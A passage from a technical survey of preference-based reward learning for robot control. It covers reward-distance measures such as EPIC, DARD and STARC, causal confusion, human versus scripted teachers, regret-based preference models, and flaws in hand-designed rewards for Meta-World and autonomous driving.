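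This may not matter to someone who only needs that one robot, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different body. Averaging several reward networks can help, at least in small environments. In a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one, some new policies trained on a single network did substantially better than the originals, but almost as many did substantially worse. With an average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. Single networks sometimes gave high rewards to places the clips had barely covered, and averaging reduced these errors. The effect of longer training didn't clearly appear in the grid environments.

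### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Training a policy to inspect a reward takes a lot of computation, and the results can be misleading. The policy may do badly because the algorithm failed, even though the reward is good, or it may do well despite a bad reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives the example of a user who likes outcome A best, then B, then C, and a network that has learned the order A, C, B. The robot goes to A and gets a perfect score, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

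Gleave and colleagues' alternative is EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which calculates a distance between two reward functions directly. It has two steps. The first removes any potential-based shaping, because shaping changes a reward's values without changing its optimal policy. For a move from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, EPIC replaces the reward $R$ with

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

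where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn at random. If someone shapes $R$ with a potential $\Phi$, the first term gains $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The second term loses $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the third gains $\Phi(s)$, which cancels both, and the remaining constants cancel too.

The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of recorded moves and turns it into a distance:

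$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Two rewards that differ only in shaping, scale and zero point have $\rho = 1$ and a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

A small distance comes with a guarantee. If $D$ is the distance between the expert reward $r$ and the learned reward, the optimal policy for the learned reward loses at most

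$$\frac{16K\,\lVert r\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

of expert return, where $\lVert r\rVert_2$ measures the size of the expert reward. The earlier $2e/(1-\gamma)$ guarantee needs a small error everywhere, whereas this one accepts a small error on average. The price is $K$, which has to be at least as large as the ratio between how often either optimal policy makes a move and how often that move occurs in the comparison data. If a policy makes a move 100 times as often as the data do, $K$ is at least 100. If the data lack the move altogether, there is no guarantee.

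In a maze task, EPIC distance from the expert reward predicted quite well which learned rewards would train good policies. A reward learned from preferences had a distance of 0.069, and the policy trained on it returned −5.6, against −5.2 for the reference policy. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies returned −27.3 and −30.7.

Gleave and colleagues then designed a reward, "Mirage", to make their own method fail. It equals the expert reward except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Its distance from the expert reward was only 0.017 when measured on recordings of random movement and 0.00005 on expert recordings, yet a policy trained on it had a return of −30.4. The distance rose to 0.397 when measured on a mixture of expert and random behaviour, which sometimes got round the wall and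 then strayed.

This weakness is serious because misidentified rewards resemble the Mirage reward. When Tien and colleagues calculated EPIC for the feeding task on the recordings used to fit the reward, the network trained on noisy labels seemed closer to the expert reward (0.136) than the one trained on perfect labels (0.165). On the states visited during policy training, the noisy-label network was farther away (0.164, compared with 0.130). But researchers have those states only after training a policy, and EPIC was meant to make that training unnecessary. EPIC did better when the food was hidden. The distance on the original recordings was then already 0.684, compared with 0.165 when the food was visible.

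Another problem is that EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so its formula includes rewards for moves that can't happen, such as an arm jumping from one pose to another in a single step. A network isn't trained on such moves, so the rewards it gives them are arbitrary. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) compared two learned rewards for a version of Reacher, one learned from preferences and one fitted directly to reward values. On recordings of random movement, EPIC rated the preference-based reward slightly closer to the expert reward, with a distance of 0.165 against 0.182. But the policy trained on it returned only 32.8, against 82.3 for the policy trained on the other reward. Wulfe and colleagues' own measure, DARD, uses a model of the robot's movement to draw nearly possible moves, and it ranked the two rewards correctly.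 They warn that DARD works poorly when all nearby moves earn similar rewards, which is common in robotics with short time steps and smooth rewards.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also object to the form of EPIC's guarantee. It measures the loss against the size of the reward, but they argue that the difference in return between the best and worst policies is what matters. If a reward contains large numbers but every policy earns nearly the same return, a loss can be small relative to the size of the reward and still be most of that difference. Their STARC measures bound the loss relative to the difference instead. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC measure most like EPIC correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

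None of these measures can evaluate the expert reward itself. If robots can exploit the expert reward, they can also exploit a learned reward at distance 0 from it.

### Reward confusion since 2024

Later work has focused on one cause, *causal confusion*, in which a network rewards a feature that merely accompanies the behaviour the teacher wants. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six grid-world tasks to elicit this mistake. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In good recordings the agent stops at the goal, so a network may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere.

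Their remedy is to choose the most informative recordings and have the teacher rank them all. On a task with lava to avoid, this raised the average return over five runs from 8.7 to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation from 12.8 to 2.0, mostly because fewer runs relied on the wrong feature. With only five runs, the evidence is suggestive at best. On a door-finding task, all four methods scored between 1.55 and 1.68. The main results include no policy trained on the expert reward, so they don't show whether the learned rewards were wrong or the task was too hard.

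Robotics researchers have tried asking teachers to explain their preferences. In an example from *PREDILECT* (2024), a person chose one of two clips and explained that the robot had gone unnecessarily close to a group of people. The choice alone doesn't convey this, so the method uses a language model to extract such details from the explanation and trains the reward network on them as well as on the choice.

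*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) measured the confusion on simulated robot arms. Each scene had a large cube and a small one, and a scripted teacher always preferred the clip in which the arm handled the large cube. In the picking-up task, the large cube was always red during training. A network trained on 1,000 such comparisons correctly predicted 98% of new ones. When the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54%, about the same as guessing. Networks that worked from camera images did worse. On a pulling task, accuracy fell from 100% to 5.3%, so the network almost always chose the red cube whatever its size.

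More comparisons of the same kind can't separate size from colour, because the two always go together. When networks were trained on two tasks at once, increasing the comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task brought only marginal gains for methods that didn't use reasons as Hwang and colleagues propose. Their method attaches a reason to each answer, such as "the cube is larger", and a language model turns it into a direction in the network's representation space for clips. Training then makes the network base the preference on differences along that direction and treat the two clips as equal in other respects. This raised accuracy after the colour swap from 60% to 82% on the picking-up task, and to 91.3% with 2,000 comparisons. With reasons for only a quarter of the answers, accuracy still reached 78.3%.

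More varied data also helped, even without reasons. Training one network on four tasks, two with a large red cube and two with a large blue one, raised its accuracy on the image-based pulling task from 5.3% to 58.7%. A program wrote all the reasons in these experiments, and they were always correct, whereas people may give vague reasons or leave out the one that matters. The colour swap exposed the confusion only because the researchers had planted that confusion and knew which feature to change.

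## Whether the expert reward agrees with human judgement

When Lee and colleagues trained the Control Suite's walker on its expert reward for the PEBBLE paper, the walker earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. They then trained it on their own answers to 200 queries about one-second clips, and it learned to walk more naturally, on both legs. In this case, the expert reward left out something these people wanted, contrary to premise 4, which holds that the expert reward captures what people want.

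### Two gaits with the same score

The walking reward depends only on the torso's height, lean and forward speed. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the benchmark, lists no term for the legs. A walker that hops on one leg at 1 m/s, with its torso upright and at full height, therefore earns 1 per step, the same as a walker that uses both legs.

For the same reason, normalised return doesn't capture the improvement. If the one-legged reference policy scores all 1,000 points in an episode, a two-legged policy can at best equal it. If the two-legged policy's torso dips a little with each stride and it scores 970, its normalised return is 97%, slightly below the reference, even though people see a clear improvement. Subtracting the score of a trivial reward changes the scale, but the two-legged policy still ranks lower.

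The scripted teacher has the same limitation because it applies the same formula. If both gaits earn the maximum reward of 1 at every step, a fifty-step clip of either totals 50, and the teacher rates them as equal. A preference-learning method could not learn which gait to choose from such queries, however many it made.

The evidence that the human-taught gait is better consists of video frames, and Lee and colleagues both taught the walker and judged the result. They give no score for it. Few people would dispute their judgement after seeing the frames, but one striking example doesn't show how often expert rewards conflict with what people prefer.

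Whether the one-legged gait is a fault also depends on the purpose of the reward. Tassa and colleagues wrote their tasks to compare learning algorithms. They tested each task with a variety of algorithms and revised it until they were satisfied that the physics had no loopholes and at least one algorithm solved the task correctly. They note that the suite's humanoid can solve its task with many styles of movement, including running backwards or sideways, and they say this helps exploration. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), which re-implements the walker, describes the goal as walking forward at a steady speed, which a one-legged gait can achieve. Premise 4 may therefore be true for someone who wants an upright body to move forward, but not for someone who wants it to walk like a person.

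### Fifty people for every pair of clips

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test with the same walker. It compared a scripted teacher with a crowd on standing, walking and running. For each task, the researchers trained one policy on the expert reward, one on a reward learned from the script's answers and one on a reward learned from people's answers. They trained every policy with SAC for 500,000 steps. Some of the researchers had also run the 2023 experiments on label budgets.

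The preference-trained policies received 1,000 labelled pairs in ten rounds, the first after 10,000 steps and the last after 190,000. In each round the researchers sent 200 pairs to the crowd, and 50 people judged each pair. Participants could choose either clip, call the two equal or say they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label, and the researchers dropped pairs on which most people couldn't tell. They then drew 100 of the remaining pairs at random for training.

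The scores are normalised returns, averaged over each stretch of training and over ten seeds:

| Training steps | Teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0–190,000 | Script | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000–500,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000–500,000 | Script | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Whole run | People | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Whole run | Script | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

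While the queries continued, the policies performed almost equally well whether a script or the crowd answered them. They diverged after the last round, when the learned reward stopped changing but the policies kept training. On the standing task, the policy trained on the script's answers then came close to the upper bound, while the one trained on the crowd's answers did not improve.

The late gaps are 0.35, 0.11 and 0.07, and the spreads reported with the late scores are between 0.03 and 0.05, so the gap is clear for standing and least certain for running. The ten human-taught runs are not fully independent, because the researchers made ten versions of each round's data by sampling from the same 200 labelled pairs. Runs taught by ten separate crowds might have varied more.

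The first round gives the cleanest comparison, because the walker had explored without any task until then, so people and script judged identical clips. Metcalf and colleagues fitted a reward to each set of answers and trained a policy on it for 20,000 steps:

| Task | Score with people's answers | Score with the script's answers | Answers that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 71% |
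| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 75% |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 58% |

Policies trained on people's answers did better on all three tasks. The lead is probably small in absolute terms, because the reference policy had barely begun to learn by then. A score of 1.01 on running means both policies ran about equally badly. The lead also disappeared in the averages over the first 190,000 steps.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early lead to ties. The script never labeled two clips a tie, even when both showed aimless flailing, whereas people often did. This fits B-Pref's finding that a teacher who declares near-equal clips a tie can be more useful than one who always picks the clip with the higher total reward.

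On the running task, human and scripted labels matched only 58% of the time, yet the policies trained on them scored almost the same. Similar performance evidently doesn't require close agreement on labels. Part of the reason may be that the script never produced ties, so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch, even though calling two nearly equal clips a tie does little harm. The drone designer's 60.7% agreement with the expert reward therefore doesn't by itself imply that a drone trained on the designer's preferences would earn a low expert return.

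Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed did not help either. After one round, policies trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement scored lower than those trained on 100 random pairs on standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), though slightly higher on running (1.08 against 1.01). The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on every task. The high-agreement pairs probably helped less because they were easy to judge, and a network trained only on easy pairs learns little about closer ones.

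### Can't see it, or don't mind it?

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that once a policy's behaviour is close to the target, people guide it less well than the script does. Two walkers whose torsos differ in height by three centimetres look much the same in a short video, but the script adds up the expert reward over each clip and always picks the higher total. On this reading, the expert reward describes the task fairly, but people cannot see small enough differences to apply it.

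The same scores could arise if people saw the differences but didn't care about them. The standing reward is the posture part of the walking formula, $(3h + u)/4$, where $h$ measures torso height and $u$ uprightness. A walker in a stable crouch with $h = 0.5$ and $u = 0.9$ would earn 0.6 per step, roughly what the crowd's policy earned. If people were asked which of two clips is the better example of standing, they might consider a crouching walker and a taller one equally good. The policy would then be doing what people asked for but still earn 40% less than the expert return.

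The study's other measurements don't settle whether participants found the clips harder to tell apart as training went on. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement among participants with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, just before the gap opened. If the clips had become harder to tell apart, agreement should have fallen. But late in training, more pairs may have included an obvious failure that everyone rejected, which would raise agreement even if people couldn't distinguish two good clips. For walking and running, ties were still about as common as preferences in the last round, and a tie can mean either that people saw no difference or that they saw one and didn't mind.

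On standing, which has the largest gap, the crowd's answers matched the script's slightly more often towards the end. That fits neither interpretation well. The gap may be partly due to the reward network, which can be wrong in states that no query covered. Metcalf and colleagues also suspect that the rewards learned from people generalised less well to new behaviour close to the target. Scoring the crowd's policy and the reference policy under both rewards, as Tien and colleagues did for the feeding robot, would help check this.

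In the walking task, the policy that people trained ran instead of walking, with both feet off the ground at once. Metcalf and colleagues took their walking instructions from Christiano and colleagues, who told their contractors to favour movement to the right and use height only to break ties. Anyone following that rule picks the faster of two upright walkers, even when both exceed 1 m/s and the expert reward treats their speeds as equal. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the wording of the instructions rather than from what people saw or wanted.

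To separate the two readings, researchers could show people late pairs that differ clearly under the formula and ask both a factual question, such as which torso is higher, and the usual question of which walker is standing better. If people get the factual question wrong, they can't see the difference. If they get it right but still call the clips equal, they don't care about the difference, and if they consistently prefer the walker with the lower torso, they want something that the formula penalises. Researchers can't settle this by taking more measurements of expert return, because using that measure presupposes that the formula is right.

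### Judging by regret

A person might also reject the clip with the higher total while sharing the expert reward completely. Scripted teachers and the Bradley–Terry formula both assume that people compare the reward collected within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge instead how far the behaviour departs from the best that was possible. They call this departure *regret*. When actions have fixed results, the regret of clip A is

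$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(A) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

where $R(A)$ is the total reward in the clip and $V^*(s)$ is the highest return that any policy could earn from state $s$ onwards. A clip without a mistake has a regret of zero, however little reward it contains.

Gymnasium's walker provides an example. In clip A it runs at 3 m/s for ten steps, earning about 4 per step, but by the end it is toppling and nothing can save it. In clip B it begins off balance and spends ten steps recovering on the spot, earning about 1 per step. With invented but plausible values for the best possible returns, the sums are:

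| | Clip A: runs, then topples | Clip B: stumbles, then recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return from the start | 1,000 | 900 |
| Reward within the clip | 40 | 10 |
| Best possible return from the end | 0 | 890 |
| Regret | 960 | 0 |

The scripted teacher picks A because 40 is more than 10, but someone judging by regret picks B, as would presumably most people who want a robot that walks. Knox and colleagues give a similar example of two cars, one speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet and the other escaping a crash with a scrape.

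The two rules can also disagree when neither clip shows a disaster. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps directly away. Both clips total −2, so the usual Bradley–Terry formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Their regrets are 0 and 4, because in the second clip the robot wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. The formula gives the first clip a 98% chance if it uses negative regret instead of total reward.

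Knox and colleagues tested the idea with human participants, using a simulated delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and each move carried a small penalty that depended on the road surface and what lay there. Participants first learned these rewards as sums of money and practised driving. The researchers then collected 1,812 preferences between clips from 50 people who had shown they understood the task. Because everyone knew the reward and had been told to maximise it, the experiment largely separates how people judge clips from what they want.

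Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did. Its average cross-entropy loss on new answers was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the actual answer a typical probability of about 57% for regret and 54% for summed reward, so neither model predicted individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that ended in a more promising position relative to its start.

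With small sets of human answers, training with the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than training with the other model, but with larger sets both always did. The task was set on a grid, which is very different from controlling a robot. The regret model also assumes that people recognise good behaviour when they see it, which is less likely when the task is unfamiliar.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge a video either by the behaviour it shows or by what would happen next, depending on their training and how the question is put. Metcalf and colleagues told their crowd workers to consider only the behaviour visible in the video, which may have discouraged them from thinking ahead.

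### Consequences for the scripted teacher

If people judge by regret, the preferences of a scripted teacher that sums rewards differ systematically from theirs. B-Pref's five imperfect teachers don't cover this difference, since they all base their preferences on the reward within the clip. The Myopic teacher gives more weight to the clip's last steps but ignores what happens afterwards. A method that works well with all five teachers might therefore still give poor results with human feedback.

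A mismatch between a person and the script is therefore ambiguous evidence about premise 4. In the example of the toppling walker, a person who accepts every term of the expert reward still disagrees with the script. Researchers would need to check whether regret under the same formula explains the person's answers before concluding that the formula is wrong.

A script can judge by regret too, although it needs more than the reward formula. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues built such a teacher for six Meta-World tasks. They trained a SAC policy on each task until it always succeeded, then used that policy and its value estimates to approximate the regret of 64-step clips from weaker policies. For a learner like SAC, which earns a bonus for varied actions, they also use a known result that links regret to the optimal policy's choices:

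$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Here $A^*$ is the *optimal advantage*, the negative of the regret from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. Actions that are more probable under the optimal policy have lower regret. The teacher in PAWS preferred the clip whose actions it would have been more likely to take, so it came close to judging by regret.

A teacher that compares action probabilities depends on the quality of its reference policy. If that policy hops on one leg, the teacher would probably mark two-legged walking as a mistake, whereas the ordinary scripted teacher would at least rate the two gaits equally.

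Methods that assume people judge by summed reward have worked with human teachers, even if that assumption is wrong. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. When people answer by regret, the number that the network learns for each step approximates the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. This advantage equals the expert reward plus potential-based shaping, with the best possible return as the potential, so the robot gets feedback at every step on whether a better action was available.

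Using an approximate advantage as the reward is risky because the network may give the best action in some states slightly more than zero. If it gives 0.1 for each step of a ten-step loop, the robot gains 1 per lap and may circle forever instead of finishing. Knox and colleagues find that mistaking advantage for reward does little harm once this kind of error is controlled. Their experiments used simulated answers in grid worlds, so the explanation is promising but untested on robots.

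### The case for scripted teachers

Researchers can still use a scripted teacher to compare how many answers different learning methods need to recover a hidden reward formula, and PEBBLE's one-legged walker doesn't undermine that comparison. A script also lets them study one fault at a time, as Lee and colleagues did in B-Pref, whereas a human teacher's faults occur together.

The time needed to collect human judgements is another argument for using the expert reward. Metcalf and colleagues' 2,033 participants gave an average of 138 answers each, about 280,000 in total. At four seconds an answer, that is more than 300 hours of work to test one learning method on one simulated body. Asking only one person about each pair would take about six hours, but there would be no majority vote to filter out careless answers. A new method would also need new answers, because its policy would produce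 different clips.

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using scripts to develop methods and test their components, though they warn about the end of training. Their experiment only partly supports this conclusion because they trained a single preference-learning method. People and scripts led to similar scores for that method until the last round, but the experiment does not show that people and scripts would rank two methods in the same order.

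The ranking of methods could change with human teachers if a method relies on answers that only a script can give accurately. PEBBLE usually chooses the pairs its network is least certain about, which worked better on the four-legged robot than choosing pairs at random. A script judges these close pairs without error, but people may be guessing, so the advantage might shrink or disappear with human teachers. Comparisons between ways of choosing queries are therefore among the scripted results least likely to hold with people.

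Running several methods with human preferences, and again with preferences generated from the expert reward, would test whether the methods rank in the same order. This takes much less human labeling in offline learning, because the recordings are fixed and one set of human answers can serve every method.

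## How experts write rewards, and how the ceiling moves

The expert reward in a published comparison is usually the last of several drafts. An engineer writes a few terms, gives each a weight, trains a policy, watches what it does, changes the weights and trains again. The final reward depends on what the engineer was looking for and on the training algorithm.

Meta-World's reward for opening a door looks like the product of such a process. In the version Cao and colleagues print, up to 8 points per step depend on how far the door has turned, and up to 2 on the hand and gripper. When the hand is more than 12 centimetres from the handle horizontally, the policy loses some of those 2 points if the hand is below a minimum height. That height is about 33 centimetres when the hand is 30 centimetres away, and it falls as the hand gets closer. This makes the arm approach the handle from above, which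 has nothing to do with whether the door is open. An engineer may have added the penalty after watching an arm get stuck against the door.

### Thirty experts on a small grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 experienced practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward, and 92% had used trial and error. To study the consequences, they adapted the grid world of Singh and colleagues, in which an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

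Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, ten agents per reward, and ranked the rewards by the task metric. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, so, ignoring ties, two rewards picked at random kept their order only about 54% of the time. Changing the learning rate gave a tau of 0.11.

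Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues tested 107 handwritten rewards with four algorithms. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for PPO and a related algorithm, A2C.

Noise probably explains part of this. An average over ten agents is imprecise, which pushes tau towards zero, and the order of many equally poor rewards means little. But some differences were too large to be noise. One reward gave −1 in every state except the one with neither hunger nor thirst, which earned 0.1. Over 1,000 further runs per setting, agents trained on this reward averaged about 94,000 of a possible 400,000 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 with 0.99.

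In the most extreme difference between algorithms, one reward scored 232,055 with DDQN, a variant of DQN, and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs of each, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, but it had shrunk, as expected for a result picked for being extreme.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for this task. Most were doctoral students, and all had researched reinforcement learning methods, used them in research or passed an in-depth course on the subject. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents, and they tried about four rewards each. The algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

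Many of the final rewards specified the wrong task. The researchers checked each reward by computing its optimal policy and comparing that policy's score on the task metric with the best possible score. 83% of the rewards passed when food and water were close together, but only 47% passed when the two were in opposite corners.

One participant gave a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. On the small grid, with food nine steps from water, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step. A successful trip to the food earns 0.5 per step on the way, 1 per step for roughly ten steps of eating, and −0.05 per step on the way back, which also averages about 0.5. But the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so on 61% of trips it can't eat when it arrives. Staying at the water is therefore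 better, so the optimal agent never eats. With food three steps away, the trip is worth making.

Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to how people chose the reward values. In the sessions, 83% of participants ranked the states from worst to best and gave each a matching reward. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, so a small reward an agent can collect forever may be worth more than a large one it has to work for.

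This supports the approach of *Inverse Reward Design*, which interprets a written reward in light of the situations its designer had in mind. The method plans cautiously in new situations, because the reward may not describe what the designer would want there.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants (15 of the 22 they could assess) had fitted their reward too closely to their algorithm or settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier reward beat the final one by a set margin under any of three standard algorithms. This test is loose because it doesn't require the final reward to have been better in the participant's own set-up, so some of the 15 may just have picked a worse reward. The large computational experiment is better evidence of overfitting.

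The results still matter for the ceiling, because an engineer who tunes a reward while training with SAC is likely to end up with one that suits SAC. A reference policy trained with SAC then scores high, but one trained with PPO may not, which would give a preference-learning method built on PPO an easier target. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and one to help a particular algorithm learn it, but most comparisons with a ceiling use one formula for both.

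### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

A reward can also be wrong in ways that no one notices during training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks that need only the reward formula, a description of the task and some knowledge of how the designers worked. They applied the checks to 19 papers on self-driving cars and studied ten of these in detail, mostly by writing to their authors.

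| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane | At least 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives differently from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | All 9 rewards |
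| Loopholes | The policy earns reward through unwanted behaviour | No blatant cases, but one racing car stuck to the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something important, such as passengers' comfort | Not counted |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | Not counted |
| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until the policy looked good | All 8 papers whose authors described the process |
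| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the task definition | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, and one that fails any of the others deserves a closer look.

The check on risk tolerance asks how often a car may crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. Take an invented reward that gives 10 points per kilometre, subtracts 100 for a crash and gives 0 for staying parked. A successful 10-kilometre trip earns 100, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns $50 - 100 = -50$. If $p$ is the chance of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

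$$100p - 50(1-p) = 0$$

which gives $p = 1/3$. For every successful trip there are then two crashes, over a total of $10 + 5 + 5 = 20$ kilometres, or one crash every 10 kilometres. This reward therefore prefers a car that crashes every 11 kilometres to one that never leaves its parking space.

With a penalty of 40 points, the trip that ends in a crash still earns 10, so even a certain crash scores higher than staying parked. Seven of the nine published rewards had this flaw. In the invented reward, the penalty would have to be a million points for driving to score higher than staying parked only when the car averages more than 100,000 kilometres per crash.

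By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The estimate ignores discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Discounting would usually make the rewards more lenient, because a crash at the end of a drive then counts for less.

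Engineers use small crash penalties because an untrained policy crashes constantly and, with a realistic penalty, may learn that never moving is safest. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives tolerably, or raising the penalty gradually until it reaches its proper value. A reduced penalty is a training aid and should not be part of the reward that defines the task.

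If researchers used one of the seven rewards in a preference-learning experiment, a policy that drove as recklessly as the reference policy could reach 100% of the ceiling. Similarly, a walker could reach 100% by walking backwards if its reward had the wrong sign.

Comparing a reward's ranking with people's judgements is an easy test of premise 4 because it doesn't require training a policy. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this comparison into a metric of how well the preferences implied by a reward match those of a person with a stake in the task. The paper also warns that the metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

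### One benchmark, several ceilings

Benchmark designers revise their rewards too. Meta-World's reward functions changed between its first and second versions. *Meta-World+*, the standardised edition from 2025, was partly a response to the resulting confusion, and it concludes that undocumented changes to the benchmark had made it harder to compare algorithms fairly. A newer paper may report higher scores than an older one because its algorithm is better or only because its reward is easier to learn from.

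In preference learning, a new version of the reward changes the ceiling, and it may also change how the scripted teacher answers some queries, which changes the learned reward. On tasks that researchers score by return, it also changes the scale of the scores. No conversion factor can correct for all of these changes.

Even a change that doesn't affect the optimal policy, such as multiplying every reward by 100, can move the ceiling by making the reference policy better or worse. Unless SAC adjusts the weight on its bonus for varied actions, that bonus then counts for only a hundredth as much relative to the reward. The networks also have to fit much larger numbers.

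The ceiling can depend heavily on the reward. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) used SAC to train two reference policies on each of seven Meta-World tasks, one with the benchmark's dense reward and one with a sparse reward for success. The average success rate was 99.3% with the dense reward and 69.6% with the sparse one. On peg insertion, the rates were 100% and 0%.

On the hammering task, the dense reference succeeded 97.3% of the time and the sparse one 60.7%. RL-VLM-F, the earlier method that learns from a vision-language model's answers, succeeded 72.7% of the time, which is 75% of the dense reference's rate and 120% of the sparse one's. A paper that plotted only one reference could therefore report that the method beat the upper bound or fell clearly short of it, depending on which reference it used.

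The ceiling also moves when the reward stays the same. For sweeping an object into a hole, the policy trained with SAC on the dense reward has a success rate of 79.8% in the paper by Cao and colleagues and 98.0% in that by Ni and colleagues. Cao and colleagues average the success rate over all of training, whereas Ni and colleagues report that of the final policy and start the gripper close to the object. A method with a success rate of 78% would reach 98% of the first ceiling but only 80% of the second.

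Percentages of the ceiling from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for tasks with the same name. A fair comparison needs one version of the reward, the same starting positions and training budget, and a newly trained reference policy for each algorithm. Papers could also report the success rates behind each percentage, which would at least show readers which part of the ratio had changed.

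### Correcting a rough reward with preferences

Since hand-written rewards are useful but unreliable, some researchers use them as a starting point and let preferences correct them. In the *residual reward model* of Cao and colleagues, the engineer supplies a rough guess, the *prior reward* $r_0$, and a neural network learns a correction $r'$:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r_0(s,a)\big)$$

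The reward is the sum of a fixed prior and a learned correction. Training adjusts only the correction's weights, fitting the sum to the teacher's answers with the usual Bradley–Terry formula. The prior gives the robot some guidance before the first query, so the method leaves out PEBBLE's early exploration phase.

For Meta-World, the simplest priors were minus the distance from the hand to the object and minus the distance from the object to its target. Cao and colleagues tried each separately and both together, with a scripted teacher. These are the success rates, averaged over a million training steps and five tasks:

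| Method | Success rate | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| SAC on the expert reward | 89.0% | 100% |
| PEBBLE | 64.4% | 72% |
| Prior: object to target | 69.9% | 79% |
| Prior: hand to object | 76.3% | 86% |
| Prior: both distances | 77.8% | 87% |

Using only the distance from hand to object helped almost as much as using both distances. Cao and colleagues explain that the arm has to reach the object before it can do anything else, so a good prior should reward the first step of the task.

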